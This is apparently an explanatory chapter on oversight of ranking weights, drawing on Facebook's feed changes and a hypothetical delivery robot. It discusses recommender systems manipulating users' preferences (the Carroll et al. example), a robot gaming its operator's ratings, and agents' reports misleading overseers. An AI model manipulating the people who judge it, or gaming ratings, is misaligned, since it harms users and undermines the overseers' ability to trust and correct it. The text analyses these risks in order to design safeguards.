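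Publishers soon worked out what the new ranking favoured. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. Some publishers also lost traffic in the first half of 2018, with falls of 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local forum site Topix. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before the platform existed.

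A sweep of the settings would not have revealed this in advance, because its posts would have come from publishers who had not yet adapted. The same could happen on a smaller scale with the delivery robot. If a high cost weight makes the robot stop for anyone, pedestrians may learn this and begin to walk in front of it, and the weight that worked in the first week will then cause long delays in the tenth. An operator therefore has to repeat the measurements after people have had time to adapt to a new setting.

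### The boost for reliable news

Several days after the November 2020 US election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to an emergency change. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the change raised the weight on a secret internal score for the quality of news publishers. CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. Some employees asked to keep the change. Facebook said it had always meant the change to be temporary, and in December it confirmed that it had restored the old weight, according to a report carried by Deccan Herald.

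The boost clearly changed what people saw, but it had a smaller effect on what they read. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, cite an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans. In that analysis, daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but the change had little effect on those publishers' month-to-month traffic.

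Researchers working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, also altered the feeds of consenting users for three months around the election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, this significantly changed what the users saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably change their attitudes. An operator who wants to know whether a change of weights worked has to measure whether it achieved its purpose, as well as its immediate effect.

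### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to some of this information. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Platforms must name the most important criteria and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, disclose the parameters' relative importance. The duty extends beyond the largest platforms, although Panoptykon (2023) found that the official Polish translation had wrongly limited it to them.

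A platform that offers several ranking options must let users switch between them at any time. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

Such rules would have made a 2017 statement by Facebook harder to defend. The company told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions just "a little more than likes", when it was counting each reaction as five likes. But Article 27 requires platforms to disclose only the criteria and their importance, not the numerical weights. It also doesn't specify who inside the company may change a weight, or whether anyone has to approve the change. It covers only recommender systems on online platforms, so the firm that runs the delivery robot has no such duty to the people in the corridors where the robot operates.

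### Systems that shape the people who judge them

So far the operator has made mistakes unaided. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems whose actions change how people judge them. They add a variable θ to the usual model, which stands for a person's state of mind and determines how that person scores each action. The system's actions can change θ. Designers then have to decide which θ counts, and two obvious choices are

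$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\quad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The real-time total scores each step by what the person thinks at that moment, while the initial total uses what they thought at the start for every step.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three steps of conspiracy theories total 100 and ten steps total 800. Under the real-time total, a system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have refused at the outset. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks in effect have this objective. The same arithmetic gives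 a hedonistic agent a reason to change its own weights, but here the system changes a person's preferences.

The initial total protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories, the system keeps showing them to him and may stop him from changing his mind. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each either rewarded unwanted influence or required so much caution that, in many settings, the system could only do nothing.

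Suppose the delivery firm trains its robots partly on the operator's monthly ratings. Trips at a high cost weight are slower, customers complain, and the operator gradually comes to see 0.5 as the normal weight. A robot trained on these ratings could learn to make its cautious trips slower than necessary, because the operator gives better ratings after lowering the weight. An indifference payment for the change of weight would not prevent this, since the robot gains from the ratings. The firm can avoid training on ratings from whoever sets the weights. It can also record the reasons for each weight before deployment and have someone else compare them with current practice once a year.

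### Misleading reports

The operator usually learns about the robot's trips from the robot's own reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that designers build agents to present their own processing on their own terms, and that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person can see into the loop independently. A report can mislead without any intent to deceive. If the robot's camera misses people in dark clothing, its count of near misses will be too low, and so will the cost weight it recommends.

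Researchers measure how far a recommendation moves someone by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final decision. Suppose the operator would have set the cost weight to 1, the robot recommends 0.2, and the operator settles on 0.6. The weight of advice is (0.6 − 1)/(0.2 − 1), or one half. The pathology experts gave the AI system's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that averaging the two is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In this example it is a mistake, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 2/3, so the robot goes back to using the loading bay.

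Asking operators to check more may not help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked over its results, but nobody ran the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. An operator who reads ten pages of the robot's logs may likewise feel well informed about a hazard that the robot never recorded.

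### Access to the channel

A conditioned policy responds to whatever weights it receives, no matter who supplied them. The more dependably an agent accepts changes through its designated channel, the more damage someone can do by taking over that channel. An outsider might obtain an operator's password or send false commands, while an insider already has access and may need only a plausible reason for changing the weights.

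If a program sets the weights or scores automatically, outsiders can also influence the result through the data it uses. Until September 2020, a Facebook comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the company's integrity work, worried that if Facebook demoted pages that attracted hateful comments, hostile users could bury a page by flooding it with them. The delivery robot has the same weakness if anyone can trigger its crowd sensor and send it the long way round.

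### Safeguards and what they cost

A firm can agree on permitted ranges for the weights before anything goes wrong. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators of a public debate and representatives of its participants sign a document that sets limits for each weight and conditions for adjusting it. The delivery firm could do this with its staff and the building's tenants, who might accept cost weights from 0.8 to 2 as long as tests have covered that range. An agreed range can be unsuitable in situations that nobody foresaw, so someone must have the authority to leave it, and should have to explain the decision within a day or so.

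The document can also define what counts as a good reason for a change. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists three grounds for changing an agent's goal: the designers specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or the desired goal has changed. Requesters could state on a form which one applies. The last is broad enough to cover private motives, so it deserves the most scrutiny.

Two-person approval reduces both mistakes and abuse. If each person would wrongly approve one harmful request in ten, and their errors are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both. But if both rely on the same report from the robot, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other, and the rate may stay near one in ten. Getting a second approval takes time, and the second person has to be reachable at night, so it makes sense to require one only for changes that reduce caution, and to let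 one person raise the cost weight immediately within the tested range.

Requiring more than one person to approve any cut to the minimum safety weight guards against pressure as well as carelessness. But the minimum can still fail if whatever competes with safety is not capped. Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores. Most posts scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Those posts still had 500 million points after demotion and stayed at the top of the feed. Facebook also gave live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and lowered that cap to 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. The drawback of a minimum is that it still applies in the rare cases when it is too high. A robot carrying a defibrillator should perhaps go through the loading bay, and the firm would need a separate, tested mode for that.

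Logs should record each old and new value, who changed it, the reason, and the evidence that person had seen. Neither the agent nor the people who change the settings should be able to edit the logs. Storing logs is cheap, but they only protect people if staff spend time reading them. Staff may hesitate to make a needed change if they expect to be blamed for it. Outsiders without access to these records depend on leaks. Nieman Lab (2021) notes that the documents behind the reports on Facebook's reaction weights were among those shared with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

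Evidence that does not come from the agent is probably the most valuable safeguard, and the most expensive. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's own measures of interaction looked good, but many users told its data scientists in surveys that their feeds had become worse. The delivery firm could use fixed cameras, reports from people in the corridors, and random inspections. If the fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and staff inspect ten at random, a fault that affects 5% of trips has a 40% chance of being found on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. A fault that affects one trip in a thousand has only a 7% chance of being found within a week. Inspections are good for finding common faults that the robot fails to report, but the firm needs an easy way for bystanders to complain about rare ones.

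### Should one person hold the control?

The main argument for letting one person set the weights is speed. In November 2020, staff raised the alarm, and within days one executive's agreement was enough to change what more than two billion people saw. By contrast, the proposal to give angry reactions less weight went through several rounds of debate in 2019 and failed each time. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, although the evidence suggests that cutting the weight would have been the cautious choice. One decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible than a committee, if outsiders know who it is.

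The same concentration of control let Facebook put its own interests first. In 2020 a team asked Zuckerberg to remove a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. An early version of the change had reduced false content about politics and health. He was open to testing it more widely but, according to a memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced interactions. Another team built a model to demote posts that users would consider bad for the world. The model reduced the number of those posts in the feed, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company approved a weaker version that left more of them in. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

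The owner of a control can also reverse course without consulting the people affected, as Meta did with news, giving readers and publishers no vote on either change. Talaga and colleagues counted reactions to posts by 40 US news organisations as a rough measure of visibility. Reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, after Meta had decided to show less news, while reactions to pages of shops, restaurants and sports leagues rose. Meta ended the policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets.

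People also disagree about what counts as a correction. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said "healthy" was a cover word for showing less conservative content, and Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018. The company said its changes targeted misinformation, but outsiders couldn't check this because its scores for publishers were secret.

The delivery firm can set different rules for making the robot more cautious and for making it less cautious. One person on duty could make it more cautious at once, but the change would lapse after 24 hours unless a second person renewed it. Only someone whose pay does not depend on delivery times could make it less cautious. News ranking is harder, because any change of weights helps some publishers and hurts others, and neither direction is clearly the cautious one. It would help more in that case to publish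 each change with its reasons and an end date, and to let people outside the company test its effects.
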